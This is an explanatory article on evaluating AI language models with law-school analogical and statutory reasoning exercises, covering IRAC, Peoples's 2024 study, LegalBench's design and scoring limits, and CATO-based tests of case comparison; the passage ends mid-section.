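# Testing AI systems with law-school exercises in analogical and statutory reasoning

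## The reasoning exercises that law students do

Legal reasoning exercises are short practice problems that give law students some facts, supply or name the law (a rule, a few decided cases, a statute) and ask how it applies. American law schools introduce this skill in the first year, and students use it in exams and later in practice. More recently, researchers have given similar problems to AI systems, mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The legal scholar Lee Peoples, for example, has tested them on exercises like those students get. How much we can learn from a score on such a test depends partly on what the exercises ask for and what their writers designed them to do.

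### IRAC

American law students learn to set out a legal analysis in the order Issue, Rule, Application, Conclusion (IRAC). The issue is the legal question that the facts raise, and the rule is the law that governs it. The application connects the rule to the facts, and the conclusion answers the question. Bauer (2025), in *Teaching Cases*, compares IRAC to a syllogism: all men are mortal (the rule), Socrates is a man (the application), so Socrates is mortal (the conclusion).

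Teachers use many versions of IRAC. CRAC puts the conclusion first, and CREAC adds a step that explains the rule through earlier cases. Bauer cites Tracy Turner, who surveyed thirty textbooks and forty-seven articles and judged the variants more detailed than IRAC but consistent with it. Some schools teach two versions. According to *IRAC* (2021), a handout from the Minnesota law school Mitchell Hamline, first-year students there learn plain IRAC in one course, because it suits exams with many issues, and a more advanced form in another.

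A marker who checks only the conclusion ignores the other three parts of the answer. An answer can state the wrong rule or skip the application and still reach the correct conclusion, because many of these questions have only two possible conclusions.

### One set of facts, worked three ways

In an invented case, a clerk in a hardware shop sees a customer, Ms Reyes, put a tape measure in her coat pocket. Ms Reyes pays for a tin of paint and heads for the exit. The clerk stops her and tells her to wait in the office, where she sits for forty minutes. The clerk doesn't look at the tape measure, because only the manager deals with thefts and the manager is at lunch. After twenty minutes, the clerk rings the police, hears a recorded message asking callers to hold, and hangs up. The manager comes back, finds Ms Reyes's initials and some old paint on the tape measure, and lets her go.

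Ms Reyes sues the shop for false imprisonment. In Texas, that means willfully detaining someone without consent and without legal authority, according to the state supreme court's 1998 opinion in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Resendez*. So the shop needs some legal authority for what the clerk did.

Rule-based reasoning means applying a stated legal rule to a set of facts. Suppose the exercise gives this rule: a shop may detain a customer whom its staff reasonably believe to have stolen goods, if they do so in a reasonable manner and for a reasonable time. The student splits the rule into its conditions and looks for the facts that bear on each. The belief condition is easily met, because the clerk saw Ms Reyes pocket something that the shop sells and walk off without paying. It doesn't matter that she turned out to own it, because the condition concerns what the staff could reasonably believe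 at the time. The manner seems reasonable too, since nobody used force. The time condition is harder. Forty minutes is long when a glance at the tape measure would have settled the matter, so the shop probably loses. But the rule sets no number of minutes, and another student could argue that a junior clerk does well to wait for the manager. Both students have done the exercise, because they used the facts to argue whether the time was reasonable. A student who writes only that forty minutes is unreasonable has skipped that step.

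A decided case can help with a vague word like that. Analogical reasoning means arguing that a new case should be decided the same way as an earlier one, or differently, because of their similarities or differences. Suppose the exercise adds a precedent, also invented, called *Moss v. Harbor Books*. A bookseller saw a man slip a paperback into his bag and kept him in a back room for fifteen minutes while she went through the till records. The court found the detention reasonable because she had spent the whole time finding out whether he had paid. The hardware shop's lawyer would point out that in both cases a member of staff saw the customer put the goods away, and the customer waited in a private room. Ms Reyes's lawyer would draw a distinction, which is a factual difference that gives a reason not to follow the earlier case. She would argue that the clerk, unlike the bookseller, wasn't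 checking whether the customer had paid. The court in *Moss* based its decision on the checking, so this difference matters, while the difference in what the two shops sold does not.

Rule-based and analogical arguments look almost the same in abstract form. Bauer takes the patterns from the legal scholar Brian Larson. In the rule-based one, legal category A applies in every case with features *f*₁ to *f*ₙ; the new case has those features; therefore A applies. In the analogical one, A applied in one earlier case, which had features *f*₁ to *f*ₙ; the new case has them too; therefore A applies. Because the analogy relies on one case instead of every case, both its premises can be true and its conclusion false if the shared features were not the ones that decided the earlier case.

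In *Analogical Reasoning*, a textbook chapter from Georgetown's law school, McMahon and Bonneau (2017) use steak to show that two things alike in one way may not be alike in another. Filet mignon and New York strip both come from a cow, but if the filet is pink inside, the strip won't necessarily be, because the filet is pink only because of how the diner ordered it. A lawyer therefore has to decide which similarities matter, and McMahon and Bonneau look mainly to the legal rule, then to the policy behind it. The stage of each lawsuit also matters, because it limits which facts a court may consider.

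Good lawyers can disagree about whether a precedent applies to a new case. McMahon and Bonneau describe two federal judges who ruled in 2013 on the US National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records. Both considered *Smith v. Maryland*, a 1979 decision in which the Supreme Court allowed the recording of numbers dialled from one suspect's home. Judge William Pauley described the cases broadly, reasoning that callers in both had given information to a phone company and so could not expect privacy. Judge Richard Leon described them in detail, contrasting one landline in a targeted investigation with nearly every phone in the country, and refused to follow *Smith*. Higher courts later set aside both rulings, at least in part. A marker who accepted only one answer would have to fail one of the judges.

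Scholars also disagree about how far analogy is a separate skill. CALI's *Rule-based Reasoning, with Analogy-based Reasoning Added*, a chapter of an open legal writing textbook, treats all legal argument as resting on rules, with analogies added where a key term needs explaining. *Legal Reasoning* (Cambridge University Press, 2022) includes the stronger argument that common law courts seldom reason by analogy, because a rule usually governs the case already. Larson's count of how lawyers use precedents, which Bauer reports, partly supports each side. In 55 federal court opinions and the 144 briefs behind them, judges and lawyers cited cases for a rule or a quotation twice as often as they used them as worked examples, but they used them as examples twice as often as they used them for policy arguments. The count covers only what people wrote, and a judge may cite an example without having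 relied on it to decide the case.

Statutory reasoning means working out what a written law requires on given facts. For Ms Reyes, suppose the exercise now drops the rule and the precedent and supplies this short invented statute:

> (a) A merchant who reasonably believes that a person has stolen goods may detain that person for up to thirty minutes to investigate who owns the goods.
>
> (b) A merchant who calls the police within that time may detain the person until they arrive.

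Forty minutes is more than thirty, so subsection (a) cannot cover the last ten. The shop has to rely on subsection (b), and the phone call could now decide the case. The clerk did "call the police" in the plainest sense, but no police were coming. If an abandoned call were enough, a merchant could hold someone indefinitely, so the better reading is probably that the call has to reach somebody. A careful student would also notice that subsection (a) covers detention "to investigate" and that the clerk investigated nothing, so even the first thirty minutes may fall outside it. A student who only compared the two numbers would reach a defensible conclusion but miss half of the analysis.

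The law in these examples is not, and need not be, the law of any particular place. In the real *Resendez* case, a security guard saw a shopper eating from a bag of peanuts with a Wal-Mart price sticker on it. The shopper said she had bought them the day before at another branch. The court found it reasonable to detain her for ten to fifteen minutes and held that the store had no duty to confirm or refute her story. A student who applied that holding to the *Moss* exercise would get it wrong, because the outcome in *Moss* depended on such checking.

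### A typical workbook

*Legal Analysis: 100 Exercises for Mastery* (Hill and Vukadin, 2017) is a collection of such exercises, arranged by kind of reasoning. Hill and Vukadin both taught legal writing at Texas Southern University. Despite the subtitle, the second edition has 118 exercises: nine warm-ups from everyday life, the 91 counted below, and eighteen shorter ones for a single class.

| Kind of exercise | Beginning | Intermediate | Skilled |
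|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Analogical | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Statutes with cases | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Statutes with legislative history | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Two of the intermediate analogical exercises concern the shopkeeper's privilege to detain suspected thieves, which the hardware shop would claim. Others deal with burglary, adverse possession, or whether teeth are a "dangerous weapon".

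Hill and Vukadin make the exercises harder at higher levels by using more complicated facts, more cases and statutes, and longer answers. Early analogical exercises have one or two precedents, while late ones have several that the student must fit together. The levels reflect Hill and Vukadin's own judgment of difficulty, not how many students get each exercise right. Tasks that are hard for a student, such as keeping five cases in mind at once, may not be hard for a computer. The chapters also don't completely separate the three kinds of reasoning. The statutory exercises include cases, so a student could read the statute well and still get a precedent wrong.

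Students need no prior knowledge of the subject. Each rule-based exercise includes its rule, and when an exercise only names a case or statute, students can look it up on one of the free websites that the book lists. Hill and Vukadin edit some opinions and adapt some rules from several jurisdictions, so some of the law is artificial, and they warn students not to learn the law from the book. They want to give students practice, on the premise that every law student could master legal analysis with enough of it. They also want students to get feedback on the exercises from a teacher, a classmate or a sample answer, which shows one acceptable analysis.

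### Exercises, course exams and the bar exam

Course exams serve a different purpose from workbook exercises. The American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, distinguishes formative assessment, which gives students feedback while they are still learning, from summative assessment, which measures what they have learned by the end (quoted in SMU's *Assessing Student Work*). Workbook exercises are mostly formative, though a professor can grade them. The final exam is summative, and it usually determines the whole course grade, according to the University of Illinois.

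The usual law school exam is an "issue spotter", a long invented story in which students must find every legal problem. They must also state the relevant rules themselves, which a rule-based exercise would supply. Grades may also depend on how the rest of the class does. According to Seattle University's *Understanding the Law School Exam*, professors there grade most first-year classes on a curve, so an A means that a student did better than most classmates on that exam, not that the student met an absolute standard.

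After law school, candidates in most states must pass the bar exam to get a licence. The exam is meant to protect the public from incompetent lawyers, so it tests whether candidates meet a minimum standard. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which develops exam material for 54 US jurisdictions, introduced a redesigned version on July 28–29, 2026. According to NCBE (2026), the new exam lasts nine hours, three fewer than the old one, and combines subjects such as contracts, evidence and torts with skills such as legal research and client counselling. Fifty jurisdictions plan to adopt it by July 2028. A report that an AI system passed "the bar exam" could therefore refer to either version.

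Most of the bar exam requires candidates to know the law beforehand, but the performance test in the older version is close to a law-school exercise. Candidates receive a file of facts and a library of cases, statutes or rules that contains all the law they need, according to NCBE's *Preparing for the MPT*. The test is messier than a workbook problem because some of the sources are irrelevant and the facts may be incomplete or contradict each other.

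### What a benchmark adds

A benchmark is a set of fixed questions that researchers can give to many AI systems, with a scoring rule so that the marks don't depend on who is grading. Researchers can then use the scores to compare systems with each other or with people.

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) collects 162 such tasks, put together with the help of lawyers, and tests 20 language models on them. Each task has at least fifty items, and 112 of the tasks require a choice between two answers, such as whether or not a post on a legal advice forum raises a question of welfare law. *LegalBench* uses IRAC to sort many of the tasks, but each task tests one type of reasoning separately, whereas a student's exam answer has to carry the same facts through all four steps. The benchmark includes only questions with objectively correct answers, which makes scoring much easier but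 excludes questions like the one about Ms Reyes's forty minutes, on which two good students could differ.

Three terms from the study of measurement help in judging such tests. Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when the marker, the run or the choice of questions changes. A kitchen scale is unreliable if it reads 480 grams for a bag of flour and 530 a minute later. The run matters for AI systems because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

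Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A written quiz on road signs may be reliable, but it would be a poor measure of driving because people who have never driven can pass it. Legal exercises could have a similar problem, since a system might get the right outcome by guessing between two sides or remembering a well-known case, without doing the reasoning the exercise was meant to require.

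A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same test the AI system takes. A given score can look weak against one group and strong against another, so a baseline described only as "law students" is hard to interpret without knowing what year they were in, how long they had, and whether they had any reason to try.

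## Turning textbook exercises into prompts

To turn a workbook exercise into a test for an AI system, someone has to decide which sources to include, how to word the question and what earns credit. Lee Peoples did this by hand for seven exercises and marked the written answers, which made it possible to judge a whole analysis. Guha and colleagues wanted tens of thousands of questions for *LegalBench*, so they mostly chose ones with short answers that a computer can check. They covered far more law than Peoples but usually saw only the final answer.

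### Seven exercises, five systems

Peoples published his study, *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Analysis*, in the *Law Library Journal* in 2025. Kristina Niedringhaus (2026) reviewed it in *Can your AI Think Like a Lawyer?* for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend work they like. Peoples took seven sets of facts from a legal research and writing exercise book and anonymised them. Two tested rule-based reasoning and two tested analogical reasoning, with one of each pair at beginning level and the other at skilled level. The other three tested statutory reasoning at beginning, intermediate and skilled levels. He looked at statutes more closely because earlier studies had found that language models tend to hallucinate when they analyse them.

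In April and May 2024, Peoples gave the exercises to five systems. Four were general-purpose: Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Copilot 365 and a lightweight version of Google's Gemini. The fifth, Lexis+ AI, was a legal research product that had come out only six or seven months earlier. Newer models have replaced all five, so the results don't show what AI can do now.

Peoples used zero-shot prompts, which contain instructions but no solved examples. For the hardware shop exercise, a zero-shot prompt might read:

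> A shop may detain a customer whom its staff reasonably believe to have stolen goods, if they do so in a reasonable manner and for a reasonable time. Using only this rule and the facts below, decide whether the shop is liable to Ms Reyes for false imprisonment, and explain your reasoning.

The facts would follow. The prompt names the claim, so the exercise no longer tests whether the system can spot the issue. It also supplies the rule, so the system doesn't have to recall one. Without the last four words, the system could reply "yes" and stop, and a marker would have no application of the rule to read. The word "only" rules out further research, which matters for a product like Lexis+ AI.

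Peoples followed up with prompts that told the systems to work step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). He also told them not to train on his prompts. That instruction could at most keep the exercises out of later models' training data, since it couldn't affect a model already trained on the book.

### Temperature and nucleus sampling

Peoples also adjusted two settings that control how much chance goes into an answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If token *i* has score *zᵢ*, its probability is

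*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

where *T* is the temperature. Lowering *T* makes the likeliest token likelier still, and at a temperature of 0 the model simply takes the top token every time. Suppose a model has written "The detention was" and, to keep the arithmetic small, has only three words to choose from:

| Next word | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| unreasonable | 78% | 60% | 47% |
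| reasonable | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| lawful | 2% | 10% | 19% |

If this model ran at a temperature of 1, its answer would favor the shop four times in ten, and the text that follows would probably support whichever word it had drawn. One random draw can therefore decide an essay's conclusion.

Nucleus sampling excludes unlikely words. The researcher sets a threshold, say 80%, and the model keeps the smallest group of top-ranked words whose probabilities add up to at least that much. At a temperature of 1, "unreasonable" and "reasonable" together reach 90%, so the model drops "lawful" and chooses between the other two, with probabilities of 67% and 33%.

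A low temperature makes repeated answers more alike, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), found that models changed some of their answers even at a temperature of 0. They also tested o1, whose temperature OpenAI had fixed at 1.0, so a researcher repeating Peoples's procedure on that model could not lower it.

### How the systems did in 2024

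Peoples scored the answers in eight categories. Four match the parts of IRAC, so an answer that reached the right outcome without applying the rule would lose credit, as it would with a teacher. The other four cover whether the system relied on the sources as instructed, whether it stated its conclusion with certainty, whether it responded correctly to the chain-of-thought prompt, and whether it hallucinated.

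The certainty category is harder to defend. A student who sounds certain on a question as open as the one about Ms Reyes's forty minutes may have missed the difficulty, even if a client may want a firm answer. A total across all the categories would also mix legal skill with obedience to the prompt.

Claude 3 Sonnet had the highest total across the seven exercises and Lexis+ AI the lowest, but the order changed a lot from one exercise to the next. According to Niedringhaus, Copilot did best on the beginning rule-based exercise, with Claude second because its answer lacked some detail. On the skilled one, Claude came first, Lexis+ AI second with a less certain answer than the others, and Copilot last. With only one exercise at each level, we can't tell whether Copilot was worse at hard rule problems, had trouble with one particular set of facts, or had an unlucky run.

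The statutory results have the same weakness. All five systems did reasonably well on the beginning exercise, less well on the intermediate one and worse again on the skilled one. This fits the idea that harder statutes are harder for AI systems too. But even if the level made no difference, three exercises would come out in descending order one time in six. The agreement between the five systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same three exercises, and one confusing statute could have lowered all five scores. Using several exercises at each level would have made the results more reliable.

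Step-by-step prompting helped Claude, Copilot and Gemini, especially on the more complicated facts. GPT-3.5 and Lexis+ AI did not improve in the same way. In a 2022 prototype of *LegalBench*, Guha and colleagues found that such prompts substantially improved the performance of even older models, so Peoples's result suggests that the benefit depends on the system. But a follow-up prompt also gives a system another attempt, which may explain some of the gain. Asking the system to try again without mentioning steps would help separate the two effects. The question matters less for newer reasoning models such as o1, which work through intermediate steps without being prompted to.

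The study reports a 57% hallucination rate for Lexis+ AI, while each of the other systems hallucinated once or not at all. If 57% means four of seven answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 84% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The interval is a range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the result. Even a system with one hallucination in seven answers isn't clearly better. If two equally unreliable systems gave seven answers each and five of the fourteen contained hallucinations, those five would split four to one or five to none about 27% of the time.

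Peoples pointed to a May 2024 test, mostly of specialised legal systems, in which Lexis+ AI had the lowest hallucination rate. He suggested that Lexis+ AI did badly in his study because it drew on much less data than the general-purpose models. Another possible reason is that it brought in outside law. In the beginning statutory exercise, only Lexis+ AI mentioned a state rule that was critical to the answer but absent from the facts. It also cited a rule that didn't apply. A research product that brings in outside law is more likely to find a missing rule but also to cite a wrong one, and it could lose credit for both under a category that rewards relying on the sources as instructed.

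The AI testing company Vals AI (2025) compared several legal products with ChatGPT on legal research questions, and the legal products did better overall. The low rank of Lexis+ AI in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about legal products in general. Newer general-purpose models do not necessarily hallucinate less. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall, and GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

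Niedringhaus mentions no second marker and no students who answered the same exercises. If Peoples marked alone, we can't tell how far another teacher would have agreed with him, particularly on whether an answer applied the rule well. Without student answers, Claude's first place shows only that it beat the four other systems, not how any of the five would compare with a typical first-year student.

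### Building LegalBench

Guha and colleagues began with a 44-task prototype in 2022. They modelled its IRAC tasks on questions that students answer in law school or lawyers answer at work, and kept the tasks small enough for a legal professional to write one in a few hours. They also invited contributions from others and vetted them for legal correctness. The benchmark's website, Hazy Research's *A collaboratively built large language model benchmark for legal reasoning*, credits 40 contributors. The 2023 version has 162 tasks, which average 563 items each, or about 91,000 in total.

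Some contributors wrote new tasks for the benchmark, and others supplied data that legal scholars had coded by hand for earlier research but never released. The remaining tasks came from public datasets, which Guha and colleagues often had to reshape. For example, one public collection of contracts tested whether a program could find certain clauses in a long document. They split the contracts into single clauses and asked a yes-or-no question about each, such as whether the clause lets one party audit the other's books. The new version tests whether a system can recognise an audit clause, but no longer tests whether it can find one in a long contract.

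A program generated the items for some tasks, including one on diversity jurisdiction, the rule that lets American federal courts hear certain disputes under state law if the two sides come from different states and the claim exceeds $75,000. For the prototype, Guha and colleagues wrote six templates, ranging from one plaintiff with one claim to two plaintiffs suing two defendants. The program filled in the names, states and sums, producing about a hundred items from each template. This method produces many items at a known level of difficulty with little effort, though all the items from one template test much the same thing.

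Guha and colleagues sorted the tasks into six types of reasoning. The table gives the average percentage scores of GPT-4, the strongest model they tested in 2023.

| Type | What the system has to do | Tasks | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | Decide whether some facts raise a given legal question | 17 | 82.9 |
| Rule-recall | State or identify a legal rule from memory | 5 | 59.2 |
| Rule-conclusion | Give the outcome of some facts under a rule | 12 | 89.9 |
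| Rule-application | Explain how the rule leads to that outcome | the same 12 | 82.2 for correctness, 79.7 for analysis |
| Interpretation | Classify a legal text or answer a question about it | 118 | 75.2 |
| Rhetorical understanding | Identify what a passage does in a legal argument | 10 | 79.4 |

Only the twelve tasks in the third and fourth rows closely resemble rule-based workbook exercises. Nearly three quarters of the benchmark is interpretation, mainly of contracts and merger agreements because such documents are common and commercially important, though two of the interpretation tasks concern the tax code. A system's average score therefore depends much more on how well it reads contract clauses than on how well it applies rules to facts.

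In all but seven of the tasks, the system picks its answer from a fixed list, usually "yes" or "no". This lets a computer mark thousands of answers by checking whether each one matches the right label. Many tasks have far more items with one label than the other, so Guha and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which averages a system's success rates on the "yes" items and the "no" items. A system that always answers "no" scores 50%, however many of the right answers are "no".

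This kind of marking makes the format of an answer important. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, averaged 3.9% on issue-spotting, where random guessing would have scored about 50%. Guha and colleagues attributed this to the model often producing blank spaces or random characters instead of a label. The score is an accurate count of matching labels, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model could spot a legal issue.

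### Small changes to a prompt

Peoples used zero-shot prompts, but Guha and colleagues wrote instructions for each task and added up to eight solved examples where there was room. They set the temperature to 0 and, on most tasks, cut off the output after the first line, so the models could do little reasoning before answering. Every model got the same prompts, except that Claude's also had special markers around the examples and a list of the permitted answers, because its replies were otherwise hard to convert into labels.

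Guha and colleagues then tried changing the prompts. In one experiment, they gave GPT-3.5 either the name of a rule or a full description of it. GPT-3.5 did much better with the description on some tasks, including two of the six on diversity jurisdiction, but on others it did no better or even slightly worse. A second experiment compared prompts in plain English with prompts in the technical language that human annotators had worked from. GPT-3.5 did better with plain English on four of five tasks, by as much as 21 percentage points, but clearly worse on the fifth.

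In a third experiment, Guha and colleagues changed only the solved examples. For each of eight yes-or-no tasks, they drew five sets of four examples at random and compared the results. The best and worst sets gave significantly different scores on all eight tasks for Incite-Instruct, a small open model, and on six for GPT-3.5. On one task, which asks whether a sentence from a judicial opinion overrules an earlier case, switching to a better set of examples raised Incite-Instruct's score by more than 20 points.

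Guha and colleagues therefore treat their scores as lower bounds, since better prompts might raise them. That is reasonable for a single model but less reassuring when comparing models, because a prompt that suits one may not suit another. The same concern applies to the rankings Peoples got from his prompts. The problem seems to persist in newer models. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) cites a series of experiments by Choi in which models were highly sensitive to the phrasing of prompts and often disagreed with one another.

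### What a label leaves out

In one of the simplest diversity jurisdiction items, Sophia, from Nebraska, sues Ava, from Washington, for $34,000. A good student would say that the women come from different states, which satisfies one condition, but that the federal court can't hear the claim because it is below $75,000. The item's label gives only the conclusion, "no", without the reasoning.

GPT-3.5 also answered "no". When Guha and colleagues asked for an explanation, it correctly wrote that the claim was too small, but it also wrote that the parties were not diverse "because Sophia and Ava are both from different states", which gets the first condition backwards. A program that checks only the label would give full credit, but a teacher would see that the model got half the rule wrong and reached the right answer only because the other half decided the case. If Sophia had sued for $100,000,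 the same mistake could have produced the wrong answer.

Even a large number of items may not expose such gaps. A system might ignore where the parties live and look only at the sum. If the items are divided equally among the four combinations of same or different states and large or small claims, this system gets every "yes" item right, because all of those involve large claims. It also gets two thirds of the "no" items right, and goes wrong only when two people from the same state have a large dispute. Its balanced accuracy is 83%, although it never applies one of the rule's two conditions.

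To find out how much the labels don't show, Guha and colleagues asked the three commercial models to explain their answers on the twelve rule tasks. A person with legal training used a guide to mark each explanation for correctness (whether it contained errors) and analysis (whether it drew the necessary inferences from the facts). The averages, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model | Right outcome | Explanation without errors | Explanation with analysis |
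|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| Claude-1 | 79.5 | 61.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.0 | 58.5 | 44.2 |

Claude-1 and GPT-3.5 did about equally well on outcomes, but their analysis scores were almost 15 points apart. Some of GPT-3.5's explanations only repeated the facts and the rule and then gave a result. The exact gaps between the columns should be read with some caution, because the prompts differed, the outcome scores use a different measure, and the marker read only a sample of the diversity jurisdiction answers. But the prototype had shown the same pattern with older models, which nearly always did worse at applying the rule than at giving the conclusion.

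An explanation can be free of errors and still leave out a step that a teacher would want. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone uses in court to prove that what it says is true. In one item, Kelly wants to show that Henry drove negligently when he hit her, and she reports that a witness told her Henry was on his phone. GPT-4 correctly called this hearsay and recited each part of the definition. But it never explained that Henry's phone use matters because it would suggest negligence, and the marker gave it no credit for analysis.

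Many of the best workbook questions, like the one about Ms Reyes's forty minutes, can't be given a single correct label unless the writer changes the facts. The shop could hold her for six hours, or for two minutes, so that nearly every lawyer would agree on whether the time was reasonable. The new item would still mention a reasonable time, but students would no longer have to argue about what is reasonable.

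One big advantage of labels over a handful of essays is that, with enough items, researchers can group them by fact pattern and see where a system fails. GPT-4 was right on 97% of ordinary hearsay items but only 45% of those in which the statement was offered for some purpose other than proving that it was true. It seems to have tended to call out-of-court statements hearsay whatever their purpose. That group had only twenty items, but Peoples, with one exercise for each skill and level, could not have found a pattern like this.

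### Scores in October 2026

According to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score on 1 October 2026, at 88.56%. Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 88.51% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 scored 84.32%, about four points lower, and fewer than four points separate first place from twenty-seventh. Differences this small don't mean much when a new set of examples could shift an older model's score on a single task by 20 points.

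A single average also can't show which tasks account for the remaining errors. In 2023, GPT-4 scored above 95% at spotting immigration, traffic and estate issues but averaged 47.8% on the 34 tasks about merger agreements, which make up a fifth of the benchmark. If every task counts equally, a model could gain several points just by getting better at reading merger agreements, without getting any better at applying rules to facts.

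## Tests of reasoning by analogy from decided cases

An analogy is harder to turn into a checkable question than a rule. The two judges who read *Smith v. Maryland* differently in 2013 disagreed about which similarities mattered, so neither reading could be used as the correct answer. Peoples avoided this problem in his two analogical exercises by marking written answers. For a computer to mark an analogy, someone must first decide which facts count and which side each one helps. Researchers have been doing this since the 1980s, often with trade-secret cases.

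### HYPO and CATO

In a trade-secret case, a business claims that someone has taken valuable information it kept confidential, such as a recipe or a manufacturing process. HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley first described in 1984, compares such cases along "dimensions", which are kinds of factual difference that help one side or the other. A later program, CATO, instead uses 26 factors, which are recurring fact patterns that tend to favour one side in a type of dispute. Thirteen favour the plaintiff, who brings the claim, and thirteen favour the defendant. CATO treats a decided case as a list of its factors and the name of the winner.

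*Teaching with Dialectic Arguments vs. Didactic Explanations* (Desai and Ashley, 2002) uses a dispute over a cocktail called Lynchburg Lemonade. Tony Mason's tavern was the only one that made it, and he took some steps to keep the recipe secret. He disclosed the recipe while negotiating with a sales agent for the Jack Daniel's distillery, who knew it was secret. The distillery then marketed the same drink without paying him. Mason's lawyer cites an earlier case, *Boeing v. Sierracin*, which the plaintiff won.

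| Factor | Favours | Lemonade | Boeing | Distinction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations | Defendant | Yes | Yes | No, shared |
| F6: plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes | No, shared |
| F21: defendant knew the information was confidential | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes | No, shared |
| F4: defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | Plaintiff | No | Yes | Yes |
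| F12: outsiders who got the information had to keep it confidential | Plaintiff | No | Yes | Yes |
| F14: defendant used restricted materials | Plaintiff | No | Yes | Yes |
| F16: reverse engineering could reveal the information | Defendant | Yes | No | Yes |
| F10: plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders | Defendant | No | Yes | No |
| F15: plaintiff was the only maker | Plaintiff | Yes | No | No |
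| F18: the products were identical | Plaintiff | Yes | No | No |

The distillery can't use the differences in the last three rows to distinguish *Boeing*. Boeing won even though it wasn't the only maker and had no identical product to point to. Mason was the only maker and does have an identical product to point to, so Mason looks stronger on those points. Desai and Ashley report that law students often miss this and cite differences that help the other side. The table records which side each fact helps, so a computer can use it to catch the mistake.

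### CATO in the classroom

Vincent Aleven and Kevin Ashley built CATO at the University of Pittsburgh to teach students to argue from cases. Students choose the factors that fit a problem, search a small database for decided cases that share them, and compare each case's factors with the problem's.

Aleven and Ashley (1995), in *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain*, tested an early version of CATO on 17 first-semester law students. Seven worked with CATO in pairs for two two-hour sessions, with Ashley as their tutor. The other ten studied the same problems in class, using a commercial legal database. Everyone took a written test before and after. The instructors who marked the tests did not know CATO's model, or that Aleven and Ashley had mixed in some answers written by the program. The average marks for making arguments, as percentages of the maximum, were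 as follows:

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Students taught with CATO | 52 | 41 |
| Students taught in class | 56 | 46 |
| CATO's own answers | 68 | 78 |

The drop in the students' marks doesn't mean that they got worse, since the second test had different markers and was not equally difficult. The two groups did not differ significantly, but CATO's answers got higher marks than any student's. Aleven and Ashley suggest that the students had not learned everything the model could teach, but also that CATO's answers may have been easier to follow because they were better organised or because they were printed. The marking criteria were also compatible with CATO's model, which probably helped CATO because it could argue only according to that model.

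Students in a second-semester legal writing course used a larger version of CATO for three weeks. *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills* (Aleven and Ashley, 1997) reports that they improved their basic skills about as much as students taught in small groups by a highly experienced instructor, but did less well when they had to write a legal memo. CATO's own answers, which were marked blind, were among the best in the class on the skills test and below average on the memo. Judged by the skills test alone, CATO would have seemed near the top of the class at arguing from cases.

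Aleven, in *An Intelligent Learning Environment for Case-Based Argumentation*, concludes that students need complexity from the start, instead of practising the parts separately and combining them later. CATO's own marks suggest a similar caution about testing, because a system that is good at the parts can still be poor at combining them.

In a 2002 study, Desai and Ashley compared two ways of teaching college seniors admitted to law school how to distinguish cases. One group read explanations from the CATO program, while the other argued in a simulated courtroom where an opposing lawyer exploited their mistakes. On a final question about copyright, which neither group had studied with the program, the courtroom group averaged 6.4 out of 10 and the reading group 2.0. The groups did not differ significantly on the other five questions. Only 22 of the original 45 students provided usable final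 results, 15 from the courtroom group and seven from the reading group. The gap may therefore partly reflect which students stayed, and is weak evidence that arguing teaches the skill better.

### From factors to a single correct answer

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2026) turns CATO's way of comparing cases into a test for language models. It breaks the comparison into three tasks, each with one correct answer that a program can calculate.

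They define a case as a pair (*F*, *o*), where *F* is the set of factors present and *o* is the outcome, either p for the plaintiff or d for the defendant. Each factor *f* has a side *s*(*f*), also p or d. The new case is *C*₁ = (*F*₁, *o*₁), whose outcome nobody knows yet, and the precedent is *C*₂ = (*F*₂, *o*₂). A factor is a distinction if it meets either of these conditions:

- *f* ∈ *F*₂, *f* ∉ *F*₁ and *s*(*f*) = *o*₂. The side that won the precedent had a strength that is missing from the new case.
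- *f* ∈ *F*₁, *f* ∉ *F*₂ and *s*(*f*) ≠ *o*₂. The new case has a factor that helps the side that lost the precedent.

Suppose the plaintiff won a precedent case involving security measures (F6), a unique product (F15) and disclosure in negotiations (F1). The new case shares F15 and F1 and also involves a product that someone could reverse-engineer (F16). F6 meets the first condition because it helped the winning plaintiff and is missing from the new case. F16 meets the second because it helps the defendant and is missing from the precedent. The correct answer to Task 1, which requires all the distinctions, is F6 and F16.

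Task 2 is to judge how much use a lawyer could make of one distinction. For this, Zhang and colleagues add a hierarchy with the 26 factors at the bottom, eleven broader concerns above them and five legal issues at the top. Security measures are evidence that the plaintiff made efforts to maintain secrecy (a concern), which is evidence that the information was a trade secret (an issue). A unique product is evidence that the information was valuable, which bears on the same issue.

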